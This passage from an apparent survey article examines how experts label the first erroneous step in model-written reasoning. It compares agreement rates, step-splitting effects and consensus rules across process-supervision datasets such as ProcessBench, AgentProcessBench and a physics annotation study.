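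People who grade proofs can deduct a few points instead. *How to Use the Grading Tool*, a guide from the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT for people grading model-written solutions, sets a one-point penalty for a small, easily fixed computational mistake. A solution counts as correct if it would earn at least five out of seven points, so it can contain two such mistakes and still be counted as correct. Graders would presumably deduct no more than one point for a harmless notation slip.

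Another option is to score notation separately. Under Georgia Tech's *Peer Assessment Grader Guidelines*, graders give each submission up to two points for accuracy, two for justification and two for notation. Step s_0 could lose a point for notation and none for accuracy. A first-error label can't record this distinction, because annotators must either mark s_0 as the error or ignore the slip.

A slip in form can be a real failure for an agent because a tool may reject a badly formatted request, whereas a human reader can work out what 2x = 6 = x = 3 means. Many of the first errors in AgentProcessBench's HotpotQA and GAIA tasks occur in the agent's first step, and Fan and colleagues found that invalid tool calls were a frequent cause. But their prompt excuses some purely formal lapses, such as leaving out the tags that should surround the agent's reasoning.

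None of these projects reports how often notation slips cause disputes. Current models probably don't often write an equation as garbled as the one in s_0, but they sometimes reuse a symbol for two quantities or use an equals sign for an approximation. Annotators then face the same question of whether to read the step literally.

### Exploration and repaired errors

Yeadon and colleagues allow a solution to propose an approach, test it and drop it, but any false claim along the way is still an error. For example, applying conservation of energy correctly and then switching to another method is not an error. If the solution applies the law incorrectly, that step gets the first-error label, even if a later step discards the result or repairs the mistake.

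They settled on this treatment after a pilot in which six annotators independently labelled 18 solutions. When the group discussed the results, exploration was the largest source of disagreement. The final rule helps, but annotators still have to tell a proposal from a claim. "Suppose energy is conserved" is a proposal and "energy is conserved" is a claim, but "energy should be conserved here" could be either.

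The study also contains 24 solutions that reach the right answer despite a reasoning error. Yeadon and colleagues sorted them by how the error related to the answer.

| Role of the error | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of an exploration, or repaired before the conclusion | 8 | The solution claims that a matrix has rank 1, later calculates its rank as d, and continues with the right value |
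| In a supplementary claim | 7 | The solution misdescribes a transmitted wave in a way that affects its phase, but the question asks for its amplitude |
| Numerical or algebraic, with no effect on the answer | 7 | The same wrong factor appears in two places and cancels |
| Substantive failure of the argument | 2 | The solution explains why the wrong quantity decreases, and the quantity in the question happens to decrease too |

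In the last example, the question was whether a resonance frequency moves up or down when a violin has a mute on its bridge. The model answered "down" and gave a decrease in amplitude as the reason. The frequency does go down, but because of the added mass. In the other substantive case, the model had to count the values below 14 in a series, and it wrongly treated two of them as identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still right.

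Only these two solutions lack a valid argument for their answers. Under the study's rule, 24 of the dataset's 154 solutions with correct answers (15.6%) contain an error. If the rule counted only substantive failures, the figure would be 1.3%. The other 22 solutions account for about a fifth of the dataset's 107 first-error labels, and two experts who agree on the physics could still disagree about all of them.

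The same choice can affect solutions with wrong answers. If a harmless error comes before the one that makes the answer wrong, a rule that ignores harmless errors moves the label to a later step. Yeadon and colleagues did not sort the 83 wrong-answer solutions this way, so their figures don't show how often this happens.

Counting every false claim as an error makes the annotator's task simpler, because nobody has to decide whether a repair is complete or whether a later step still depends on the original mistake. But the label may then point to a mistake that the model later corrected, and a critic that reads the whole solution, sees the repair and accepts the argument gets no credit. Yeadon and colleagues describe the self-repaired cases as particularly dependent on the annotation rules.

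The drawback grows with the length of the reasoning. A model that checks its work over many pages has more chances to produce a false claim and later correct it, so the first false claim becomes a poorer guide to whether the finished argument works. For example, a five-step solution might have a correct step, a false one, one that relies on the false claim, one that corrects it, and a final correct step.

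- For PRM800K, the annotator would mark the first step positive and the second negative, and then stop.
- For the physics study, the annotator would record step 2 and give the final answer a separate label.
- For AgentProcessBench, the labels would be +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, because an agent earns +1 for finding an earlier error and taking appropriate corrective action.

All three put the first error at the second step, but only the AgentProcessBench labels show the recovery. PRM800K's instructions allow a Great rating for a step that points out an earlier mistake. But in the second phase, annotators normally stopped before reaching such a step, unless they had missed the mistake.

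### Where one step ends and the next begins

These labels all depend on how the solution is divided into steps. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on a new line. Yeadon and colleagues asked for numbered steps with one logical operation in each, and kept the models' numbering. ProcessBench used a language model to re-split the solutions into steps.

In a solution to 2x = 6, an annotator who reads the notation literally objects to "2x = 6 = x = 3", while one who reads it charitably objects only to the final sum.

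| Division of the solution | Literal reader's label | Charitable reader's label |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps, as above | 0 | 2 |
| First two steps merged | 0 | 1 |
| Everything in one step | 0 | 0 |

If everything is in one step, the two readers give the same label even though they object to different equations. Longer steps can therefore raise exact-step agreement without resolving any disagreement about the error. Merging the first two steps puts the readers' labels on neighbouring steps, so they would agree under a measure that accepts neighbouring steps.

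Step boundaries also affect how annotators judge repaired errors. If a solution writes "the force is 12 N; no, it is 15 N" in a single step, an annotator may well accept the step because it ends with the right value. If the correction starts a new step, the earlier step contains only the false value and is much harder to excuse. A neutral step, such as a restatement of the problem, can also disappear if it is merged with the first calculation.

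The ProcessBench annotators all saw the same re-split text, so differences in step boundaries cannot explain their disagreements. But re-splitting could have altered some errors before anyone labelled them. For example, a language model splitting "2x = 6 = x = 3" into steps might rewrite it as "2x = 6" and "x = 3", which would remove the notation slip. The ProcessBench check for changed final answers would not catch this edit, because the answer stays the same.

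## Agreement rates reported by dataset builders

Many projects that label reasoning steps report how well their annotators agreed, with figures ranging from below 50% to almost perfect agreement. Much of that range comes from differences in what the annotators labelled and how the researchers calculated agreement, so the figures mean little without those details.

### First-error labels on hard mathematics

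Zheng and colleagues had three experts label each ProcessBench solution. If they did not all agree, a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth labelled it, until three had given the same label. The table shows how many experts this took.

| Problems | Final label | Solutions | First three agreed | Took a fourth | Took a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Error | 207 | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% |
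| MATH | Error | 594 | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% |
| OlympiadBench | Error | 661 | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Omni-MATH | Error | 759 | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| GSM8K | Correct | 193 | 95.9% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| MATH | Correct | 406 | 91.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | Correct | 339 | 85.0% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH | Correct | 241 | 80.1% | 13.7% | 6.2% |

GSM8K contains grade-school problems, MATH contains competition problems, and the other two sets, including Omni-MATH, contain olympiad-level problems. For just over half of the Omni-MATH solutions with an error label, the first three experts did not all give the same label. A dissenting expert may have named another step or found no error. The published rates combine these two cases, so they do not separately measure agreement on the exact step.

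The rates also overstate agreement because they leave out the roughly 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded after five experts failed to produce three matching labels. The first three experts agreed on about 66% of the 3,400 remaining solutions, weighting each row by its number of solutions. If those 3,400 are 70% of the original set, the experts started with around 4,860 solutions, and the first three agreed on only about 46% of them.

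In *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning, three annotators mark the first error in each solution, and the dataset keeps only the solutions on which at least two of them agree. Its rates for two and three matching labels therefore add up to 100% and don't show how often all three annotators disagreed.

Many other projects report agreement between two people, which is easier to reach than agreement among three. The ProcessBench rates can be roughly converted to pairwise agreement. When a fourth expert settled the label, two of the first three must already have agreed, so one of the three possible pairs matched. When a fifth expert was needed, at most one pair matched. Among retained solutions with an error label, a random pair from the first three experts therefore agreed on 74% to 78% of those from GSM8K and 56% to 65% of those from Omni-MATH.

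### Easier tasks in studies from 2023

Two older studies found almost perfect agreement on much simpler material. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of step-by-step answers by the language model PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. At least three non-specialists checked each of 1,200 answers, 300 for each of four tasks, and stopped at the first wrong step.

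Tyen and colleagues report inter-rater reliability as Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.979 for word sorting, 0.984 for multi-step arithmetic, 0.996 for logical deduction and 0.998 for tracking shuffled objects. They do not specify alongside these figures whether the items were single steps or mistake locations. A fifth task has no alpha because a program did most of the labelling.

The dataset's builders chose the tasks partly because mistakes in them were likely to be unambiguous. In one example, the model has to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step omits "hypochlorite" and gives the order as "credulity", "phone", "ponderosa". Annotators can identify this error without deciding how much justification the step needed.

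High agreement does not guarantee that the labels are right. In the arithmetic task, the researchers checked final answers by exact match and counted 255 of the 300 as wrong. Only 238 answers received a label for a mistake, so at least 17 of the answers counted as wrong had no step labeled as a mistake. Some of these may have been right answers in an unexpected format. Any others contain real errors that the annotators missed, and with an alpha of 0.984 they must mostly have missed the same ones.

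*GRACE* (Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2023) tested a method that steers a language model towards correct steps as it writes. For the evaluation, two annotators with access to the reference solutions checked 100 solutions to GSM8K problems and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step counted if it stated something incorrect or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right solution. The annotators' kappa was 0.93, and one of them then labelled the full set of 400 solutions alone.

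All 400 solutions had correct final answers, and the annotator found a major mistake in 28 of them, or 7%. If the 100 double-labelled solutions were similar, they included only seven or eight with a major mistake. If one annotator flagged eight solutions and the other flagged only seven of those eight, kappa would be 0.93, and one more disagreement would lower it to about 0.85.

Khalifa and colleagues do not specify whether their kappa measures agreement on where the mistake is or only on whether there is one. Either way, about eight flagged solutions are too few to show how reliably two annotators would choose the same step.

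Some projects had solutions labeled more than once but didn't publish an agreement rate with their description of the procedure. *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had two annotators label each of 2,999 solutions, and a supervisor reviewed any difference over the first error. Its account of quality control doesn't include how often the annotators differed. *ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had a random subset of its science and mathematics solutions annotated again to measure agreement, but its quality-control appendix gives no figure.

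### Labels on every step

More recent projects often have annotators label every step. Two experts labelled each of the 1,000 agent records in AgentProcessBench. Fan and colleagues report that the experts agreed on 89.1% of the 8,509 steps, with a kappa of 0.767.

Both experts could see official solutions and suggested labels from the language models DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Fan and colleagues argue that the experts judged independently, because the final human labels matched the models' labels only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time. The experts therefore did not simply copy the suggestions, but the suggestions could still have pushed both experts towards the same answer on doubtful steps, which would raise their agreement with each other.

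The 89.1% agreement rate leaves about 927 disputed steps, an average of nearly one per record. These may be concentrated in fewer records, because under the error-propagation rule one dispute about an early step can produce a series of mismatched labels. Agreement on the first error could therefore be higher or lower than 89.1%.

In *MedPRMBench*, two physicians labeled 5,763 steps and agreed on 84.7% of them (95% confidence interval 83.7% to 85.8%), with a kappa of 0.691 (0.669 to 0.713). These figures describe the physicians' first responses. The published labels went through a second check and a filter based on model consistency, so they may be more accurate than the agreement rate suggests.

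Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, asked for a more detailed judgement. They changed the details of well-known logic puzzles to see whether language models would notice or would repeat the familiar solution. Three evaluators examined 50 of the resulting chains of reasoning, treating each sentence as a step, and split each step into a premise and a conclusion. They then put it in one of five categories:

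- a sound step;
- a correct premise with a wrong conclusion;
- a wrong premise with a wrong conclusion;
- a wrong premise that happens to lead to a right conclusion;
- a restatement of a clue or an earlier finding.

The three pairs of evaluators agreed 90%, 93% and 89% of the time, an average of 90.7%. The evaluators also recorded more specific types of error, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues do not say which labels had to match to count as agreement. They also do not correct for chance agreement. In their published breakdown, about half the steps are sound and just under a fifth are restatements, so two evaluators labelling at random in the published proportions would agree about 31% of the time. If the 90.7% refers to the five categories, kappa would be about 0.86.

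*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports a much smaller check, in which three people followed 11 guidelines to annotate ten chains of legal reasoning from one Mistral model. The kappas for the three pairs of annotators were 0.862, 0.783 and 0.813, with a mean of 0.819. The result may not extend to other models' writing.

### Whole solutions and shared drafts

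Agreement tends to be high when annotators only have to judge a solution as a whole. In *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026), three experts decided whether a model's reasoning about a piece of code was correct. They wrote the guidelines together, then labelled each case independently. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for three or more annotators, was 0.91 on 139 code-summarisation cases and 0.95 on 252 bug-detection cases. Six code-summarisation cases (4.32%) and nine bug-detection cases (3.57%) went to adjudication.

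These experts could agree that the reasoning was wrong while having different errors in mind, so the result doesn't show how well they would locate the first error. Writing the guidelines together probably also raised agreement, since they could settle common disagreements before labelling.

In other projects, annotators start from existing labels. For *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, a human reviewer checked 64 model outputs while able to see the original model-assisted annotations. The reviewer agreed with them in 57 cases (89.1%) on whether the output contained a definite error, and in 54 (84.4%) on which of four status labels applied. The paper notes that these figures measure neither agreement between independent annotators nor accuracy.

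Annotators who start from the same draft do not always reach high agreement. *BenchTrace* (2026) compares two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as annotators of failures by AI agents. Both received the same rule-based draft. Each failure covers a range of steps, and two ranges match if the steps they share make up at least half of all the steps they cover together. For example, steps 3 to 6 and steps 4 to 7 match because they cover five steps in total and share three.

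Even with this allowance, and counting only failures that both models considered central, their agreement on location ranged from 0.506 to 0.732 across six tasks. These are F1 scores calculated from matching failures, where 1 would be a perfect match. Human experts might differ more or less than the two models did.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table covers agreement figures that involve human judgement, including those from Chu and colleagues' study of factual answers.

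| Source | Annotators | Material | What had to match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues (2024) | First three experts | 2,221 retained mathematics solutions with an error label | First-error label | 47.8% to 66.7% unanimous |
| Zheng and colleagues (2024) | First three experts | 1,179 retained mathematics solutions labelled correct | First-error label | 80.1% to 95.9% unanimous |
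| Tyen and colleagues (2023) | At least three non-experts | 1,200 answers to simple tasks | Steps or first-error labels | Alpha 0.979 to 0.998 |
| Khalifa and colleagues (2023) | Two annotators | 100 grade-school mathematics solutions | Position or presence of a major mistake | Kappa 0.93 |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2025) | Three evaluators | 50 chains of reasoning about puzzles | Classification of steps | 90.7% mean pairwise |
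| *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) | Three annotators | 10 chains of legal reasoning | Annotations under 11 guidelines | Mean kappa 0.819 |
| Fan and colleagues (2026) | Two experts | 8,509 steps by AI agents | Correct, neutral or incorrect step | 89.1%, kappa 0.767 |
| *MedPRMBench* (2026) | Two physicians | 5,763 steps of medical reasoning | Presence of an error in a step | 84.7%, kappa 0.691 |
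| Chu and colleagues (2026) | Pairs of annotators | 12,101 steps in factual answers | Sound or unsound step | 95.1%, alpha 0.726 |
| *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) | Three experts | 391 cases of reasoning about code | Correctness of the whole reasoning | Fleiss' kappa 0.91 and 0.95 |
| *HOLogicBench* (2026) | One reviewer, checking existing labels | 64 outputs on logic problems | Presence of any definite error | 89.1% |

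AgentProcessBench and HOLogicBench happen to report the same agreement rate, 89.1%. In AgentProcessBench, this is the share of steps to which two experts gave the same one of three labels. In HOLogicBench, it is the share of outputs on which a reviewer agreed with an existing annotation about whether there was any error. Neither figure measures agreement on which step is the first error.

Correcting for chance can change which dataset has the higher agreement. Chu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 95.1% of steps, and Fan and colleagues' experts agreed on 89.1% of steps in AgentProcessBench. After correction, agreement was slightly lower in Chu and colleagues' data (0.726) than in AgentProcessBench (0.767), because chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement in the first dataset and about 53% in the second.

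Agreement rates also depend on the mix of correct and incorrect solutions, even when the problems come from the same source. GRACE (Khalifa and colleagues) and ProcessBench (Zheng and colleagues) both used GSM8K, but GRACE reports a kappa of 0.93, while ProcessBench reports unanimous agreement on only 66.7% of solutions with an error label. Most of the GRACE solutions had no major mistakes, and on ProcessBench's error-free GSM8K solutions, the first three experts agreed 95.9% of the time. The two studies' results are therefore closer than they first appear.

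Annotators working on ProcessBench, GRACE and AgentProcessBench could all consult reference solutions. A shared reference probably raises agreement, because everyone can compare the model's work with the same text. It could also lead several annotators to reject the same valid alternative method, which would raise agreement but make the labels less accurate.

The rules also differ in strictness. GRACE's annotators marked only major mistakes, whereas the *PHANTOM RECALL* evaluators were told to mark an error when they were unsure and the reasoning looked questionable. This instruction raises agreement without making the step any less doubtful, because two evaluators who are equally unsure will give the same label. ProcessBench instead encouraged its experts to rely on their own judgement, which allows more disagreement.

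### Agreement and difficulty

ProcessBench allows a fairer comparison, because Zheng and colleagues used the same procedure for all four sets of problems. Agreement falls at each level from GSM8K to Omni-MATH. Among solutions labeled as containing an error, the share on which the first three experts agreed drops by 19 percentage points over that range, far more than chance would explain in samples of this size.

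Chance agreement can't explain the drop either. GSM8K solutions with an error label average 5.3 steps, so an annotator has about six possible labels, including −1. Three annotators choosing uniformly at random would all pick the same label about 2.5% of the time, compared with about 1% for the longer Omni-MATH solutions.

Length may explain part of the drop, since longer solutions give annotators more places to disagree. But agreement is about five points lower on Omni-MATH than on OlympiadBench, even though Omni-MATH solutions are slightly shorter on average. That gap is small enough to be partly chance, although it appears for both correct and erroneous solutions.

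The types of error may also change. Only 3% of the GSM8K solutions with an error label reach the right final answer, compared with 34% of those from Omni-MATH. Annotators who see a wrong answer know the solution contains a mistake. When the answer is right, one expert may find a subtle gap while another accepts the whole solution.

This can't be the full explanation, because agreement on solutions labelled correct also falls, from 95.9% to 80.1%, as the solutions get harder. All of these solutions have the right final answer, because Zheng and colleagues removed any with a wrong final answer that the experts had labelled correct.

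The published rates probably understate how steeply agreement fell as problems got harder, because they exclude solutions that the experts labelled but that were later discarded. The 30% discard rate is an average over the whole dataset, and harder problems seem likely to have lost a larger share of their solutions.

In their pilot studies, Fan and colleagues also found that tasks with complex tool use, such as those from GAIA, contained more ambiguous steps and made annotators less consistent. For this reason, they later gave the experts official solutions and model-written labels as guidance.

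## Studies in which experts labelled the same solutions independently

In the agreement rates for ProcessBench, two experts count as disagreeing if they name different steps or if only one finds an error. To tell these cases apart, a study needs several people to label the same solutions independently, and it has to report agreement on whether a solution contains an error separately from agreement on which step is the first error. Yeadon and colleagues ran a small study of this kind before labelling their main set of physics solutions.

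### The physics pilot

The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions in many subjects. Yeadon and colleagues kept the text-only physics questions that have an exact answer and require several steps of reasoning. They set nine aside for the pilot, with three model-written solutions to each.

The lead author recorded a training video and labelled the nine solutions to three of these questions to serve as worked examples. Six annotators then independently labelled the 18 solutions to the other six questions. They recorded whether the final answer was correct, which step was the first error, how coherent the solution was, and which category the error belonged to.

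Two annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 85.9% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on which step was the first error. Counting neighbouring steps as a match raised the last figure to 64.3%.

Most solutions could have had a majority label even with a pairwise agreement rate of 43.4%. If four of the six annotators choose one step and the other two both choose another, 7 of the 15 pairs match, or 46.7%. If those two choose different steps, 6 pairs match, or 40%. The same average could come from a few solutions on which everyone agreed and many on which hardly anyone did. The published figures don't show which happened.

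Step boundaries cannot explain most of the disagreement in Yeadon and colleagues' figures. Neighbouring steps account for 20.9 of the 56.6 percentage points of mismatch, or about 37%. Two people who pick different steps at random in a ten-step solution choose neighbouring steps 20% of the time, so the annotators were closer together than chance. But if they had mostly found the same error and disagreed about which side of a boundary it fell on, nearly all the mismatches would have been between neighbouring steps. This assumes that the figures cover only pairs in which both annotators named a step, which the paper does not specify.

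The researchers dropped the coherence and error-type fields after the pilot. Annotators gave the same coherence rating in 92.2% of 103 judgements, so the field did almost nothing to distinguish one solution from another. Agreement on it would also have been high but uninformative, since two people who each give that rating 92.2% of the time will match by chance at least 85% of the time. Two of the error-type categories accounted for 74.5% of 98 judgements.

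Removing the error type made disagreements harder to interpret. If one annotator records step 4 and another records step 6, the labels alone don't show whether they found the same mistake and placed it differently or found two separate mistakes. A reliable error type would have helped to distinguish these cases.

The main study kept only the final-answer and first-error labels, which Yeadon and colleagues describe as having reached usable agreement. That description is generous for the first-error label, because the annotators agreed well on whether there was an error but much less well on where it was.

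### Physicists compared with a debate between models

The main study covers 237 solutions to 79 questions. Physicists labelled 174 of them, and two language models labelled all 237 in a separate procedure. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed labels, GPT-5.5 argued against them, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also labelled the solutions independently. Claude gave a final verdict after reading the whole exchange and GPT-5.5's own labels.

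The physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 95.6% of the solutions they both labelled, and on whether the solution contained an error in 79.3%. When both named a step as the first error, they chose the same step 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for uniform guessing.

These figures compare humans with models, not with each other as in the pilot. The main study provides very little evidence about agreement between physicists, because almost every solution had only one human label. The physicists returned 204 complete annotations on 198 different solutions, including some for questions that Yeadon and colleagues later excluded, so at most six solutions had more than one annotation.

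The physicists' rates of agreement with language models (51.4%) and with each other (43.4%) are not directly comparable, because the solutions were different and the pilot's annotators worked before the researchers had settled the rule on exploratory reasoning. The models also had several chances to correct a mistake during the debate before their final verdict, whereas the pilot counted each annotator's first judgement. GPT-5.5 also wrote a third of the solutions, and a model may miss its own mistakes more often than an outsider would.

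The 51.4% probably comes from 37 solutions. Yeadon and colleagues report that in 19 solutions the physicists and the models chose the same step and it was also the final label, and 19 out of 37 is 51.4%. This assumes that any step on which the physicists and the models agreed became the final label. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 67%, which easily includes the pilot's 43.4%.

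### Two studies that labelled every step

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to predict whether a reasoning step is correct from a map of the computation inside the model that produced it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked through Boolean and arithmetic expressions, and a larger Llama model judged the steps. To check its judgements, four of the paper's authors labelled about 700 steps from 100 expressions, with at least two people labelling each step. They oversampled incorrect steps, which were rare.

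The human annotators agreed on 87.3% of steps, but their kappa was only 0.42. Together, these figures imply a chance agreement of about 78%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of incorrect steps, but it also reflects real difficulty in agreeing on which steps are incorrect. If the annotators used the "incorrect" label equally often, each applied it to about one step in eight, and when one annotator applied it to a step, another did so only about 49% of the time.

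This is surprisingly low for tasks that a program can check. When Zhao and colleagues reviewed the disagreements, they found that the vast majority concerned steps after an initial error. In one of their examples, the model has to evaluate this expression:

not ((False or (True and False)) or (True or False))

The correct value is False. In step 2 the model drops a pair of brackets, so "not" applies only to the first half of the expression, and the model eventually answers True. In step 5 it correctly evaluates "not False" as True, but it is working on the wrong expression, so this step is as hard to label as the last step of the cosine example.

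Zhao and colleagues responded by cutting each solution off at its first incorrect step. They don't report how often annotators agreed on where that step was, but if almost all the disputes were about later steps, agreement on the first error was probably much higher than the kappa of 0.42. The near-perfect agreement on similar arithmetic tasks in BIG-Bench Mistake, where annotators stopped at the first wrong step, supports this.

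Chu and colleagues' study of factual answers is much larger. Two of its six annotators labelled each of the 2,598 model answers, and no annotator saw more than one answer to the same question. They judged the steps before they saw the submitted answer or the reference answer, so they could not work backwards from a wrong conclusion.

The experts made six kinds of yes-or-no judgement, with raw agreement between 95.0% and 99.9%. They agreed on whether the submitted answer was correct in 99.7% of cases, and on whether the reasoning addressed the question in 97.1%. They agreed on whether a single step was sound in 95.1% of cases, but because answers averaged nearly five steps, 22.9% of answers had at least one disputed step.

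These figures also allow a rough estimate of agreement on the first unsound step. The published rates imply that both annotators found an unsound step in about 530 answers and disagreed about some step in around 330 of those. Since almost no answer had two disputed steps, in nearly all of these disputed answers both annotators must have flagged at least one step in common, and one annotator must have flagged an extra step.

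Their first-error labels would differ only if the extra step came before any step they had both flagged. If that happened half the time, they would agree on the first unsound step in about 69% of the 530 answers. Agreement could range from 37%, if the extra step always came first, to 100%, if it never did.

The wording of the guidelines may have produced some of the extra flags. The main rule allows an inference that follows from the evidence or from "preceding steps", but the description of an invalid inference refers to "preceding sound steps". An inference that follows correctly from an unsound step is therefore acceptable under the main rule but also fits the description of an invalid inference. The same problem divided the annotators of the Boolean and arithmetic steps.

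### From whether to where

The physics study measured agreement on the final answer, the presence of an error and its location. The bracketed figures in the table are rough chance-corrected values, calculated from the main study's proportions of correct answers (65%) and of solutions with errors (45%), and its 15.1% chance rate for the exact step. The pilot's true chance rates may have differed somewhat.

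| Question | Pilot annotators with each other | Physicists with the models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% (0.85) | 95.6% (0.90) |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 85.9% (0.72) | 79.3% (0.58) |
| Which step is the first error? | 43.4% (0.33) | 51.4% (0.43) |

Agreement falls from each row to the next in both comparisons. The last drop shrinks after correcting for chance but doesn't disappear, so the larger number of possible labels doesn't fully explain it.

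Part of the drop may arise because Yeadon and colleagues had access to the reference answers when they made their labels. A solution with a wrong answer almost always contains a mistake, and 83 of the 107 solutions with a first-error label had a wrong answer. An annotator could report an error in any of these 83 without understanding the argument, but would have to read it closely to find the first wrong step. Agreement that an error is present therefore overstates how well experts agree when they judge the reasoning alone.

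In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematical proofs, several evaluators independently graded solutions to 43 questions, which gave 144 pairwise comparisons. Evaluators agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the solution contained incorrect logic and 70.4% of the time on whether it contained calculation errors. Experts can therefore disagree a good deal about whether a research-level argument has a particular kind of fault, even when they don't have to locate it.

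The physics pilot's 43.4% is still a weak basis for generalising. It comes from six annotators in one field. Each of the 18 solutions accounts for about 5.6% of the pairwise comparisons, of which there are up to 270, and solutions to the same question share its difficulties. With only six questions, one or two confusing ones could have changed the result substantially, and Yeadon and colleagues give no confidence interval. They also didn't repeat the labelling with the final rules, so nobody knows how much the clarified treatment of exploration helped.

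The studies that cover every step have different limits. Zhao and colleagues did their own annotation, on simple expressions, and Chu and colleagues used short factual answers with the evidence attached. Both sets of results may apply poorly to long derivations in physics or mathematics.

### Misread rules, missed errors and defensible differences

An agreement rate doesn't show why two annotators disagreed. In the physics study's falling-body example, the correct label is step 2, where the wrong height first appears, but the mistake that determines the answer is in step 7. An annotator who records step 7 may have missed the wrong height, in which case closer checking would fix the problem. Or they may have noticed it but thought the task was to label the mistake that determined the answer, in which case better training would fix it.

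Neither would help when both labels are defensible. Yeadon and colleagues dropped 11 of the 90 questions intended for the main study, some because they were ill-posed and others because they allowed more than one answer. For example, the answer to one question about fatigue life depends on an assumed maximum number of cycles. The reference answer uses ten million, but one million is equally standard. An expert who follows the reference would mark the step that introduces one million as an error, but an expert who knows both conventions might accept it.

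When the *IMProofBench* researchers inspected disagreements between graders, they found that some also arose because the second grader didn't know that a result cited by the model existed and applied, and so marked the solution as incorrect. The main graders had more expertise in their own questions, so the researchers expect fewer of these mistakes in the benchmark's actual grades.

Separating these causes requires re-examining the disputed items. The pilot's annotators discussed theirs, but Yeadon and colleagues don't report how many disputes came from exploration, oversights or other causes.

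In *ArabiGEE* (2026), a study of Arabic grammatical errors, two annotators independently classified 1,000 corrected words and disagreed on 28% of them. They then reviewed the disputed words together and attributed about 60% of the disagreements to oversights, such as missed labels or overlooked grammatical rules, and the rest to differences in interpretation. They therefore disagreed on roughly 17% of all the words because of oversights and 11% because of interpretation.

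The proportions could be very different for reasoning steps. The two annotators had designed the classification scheme, so they were less likely than hired annotators to misunderstand it. They also judged the causes of their own disagreements, and an annotator who concedes in a discussion may call their own reasonable interpretation an oversight.

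## Consensus, discarding and adjudication

When experts disagree about which step in a solution is the first error, dataset builders have to choose one label or discard the solution. Some projects take a vote, some send the labels through several rounds of review, and others let one person decide. The method affects which solutions stay in the dataset and whose reading of the rules the labels follow.

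### Voting in ProcessBench

In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues accepted a label only when three experts agreed on it. A fourth and fifth expert joined the first three only if those three disagreed. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution.

Suppose five experts answer 3, 3, 4, 4 and −1 (no error). Four of them found an error, at neighbouring steps, but the solution is discarded because no label has three votes.

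About 30% of the solutions were discarded, each after receiving five labels. By a rough count from the published rates, they account for some 7,300 of the 19,200 labels that the experts produced (38%). Discarding them keeps the most doubtful labels out of the benchmark, but it also removes the cases that experts found hardest, so the benchmark can't measure how critics would handle them. Keeping these solutions with all five labels would have shown which steps experts consider defensible choices for the first error.

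A second filter removed solutions that the experts had labelled correct even though the final answer didn't match the reference. These made up less than 1% of the total and came mostly from the olympiad-level problems. At least three experts had found no error in each, so either they all missed one or the reference answer was wrong.

Wrong reference answers are not rare on hard questions. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or unphysical. They kept many of the affected questions with corrected answers, which changed the reference answer for 14 of the 79 questions in their main study.

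### How the three-of-five rule behaves

The following calculation is not from the ProcessBench paper, although it uses the paper's agreement rates. Suppose that each expert independently picks the leading label with probability p, and that experts who pick something else never pick the same thing as each other. The probability of reaching three votes is then:

- p³ with the third expert, when nobody dissents;
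- 3p³(1 − p) with the fourth, when one of the first three dissents;
- 6p³(1 − p)² with the fifth, when two of the first four dissent.

The published rates cover only the solutions that were kept, but the ratios between them don't depend on how many were discarded. The model gives a fourth-to-third ratio of 3(1 − p) and a fifth-to-fourth ratio of 2(1 − p), so p can be calculated from either one.

For Omni-MATH solutions with an error label, consensus came with the third expert in 47.8% of cases, the fourth in 25.6% and the fifth in 26.6%. If each expert independently picked the consensus step with the same probability p, the ratio of fourth-expert to third-expert cases (0.54) would give p = 0.82, but the ratio of fifth-expert to fourth-expert cases (1.04) would give p = 0.48. The other three sets of problems show the same mismatch.

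| Solutions with an error label | p from the third and fourth experts | p from the fourth and fifth experts |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| MATH | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.82 | 0.48 |

No single value of p fits the published figures. The best compromise for Omni-MATH is about 0.71, which predicts 42%, 37% and 21%. With 759 solutions, the gap is far too large to be chance. More solutions than predicted reached consensus immediately, and more needed all five experts.

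Allowing dissenting experts to choose the same label doesn't help. The leading label still needs a probability of at least 0.82 to match the first ratio, in which case no more than about 14% of the retained solutions could have needed a fifth expert.

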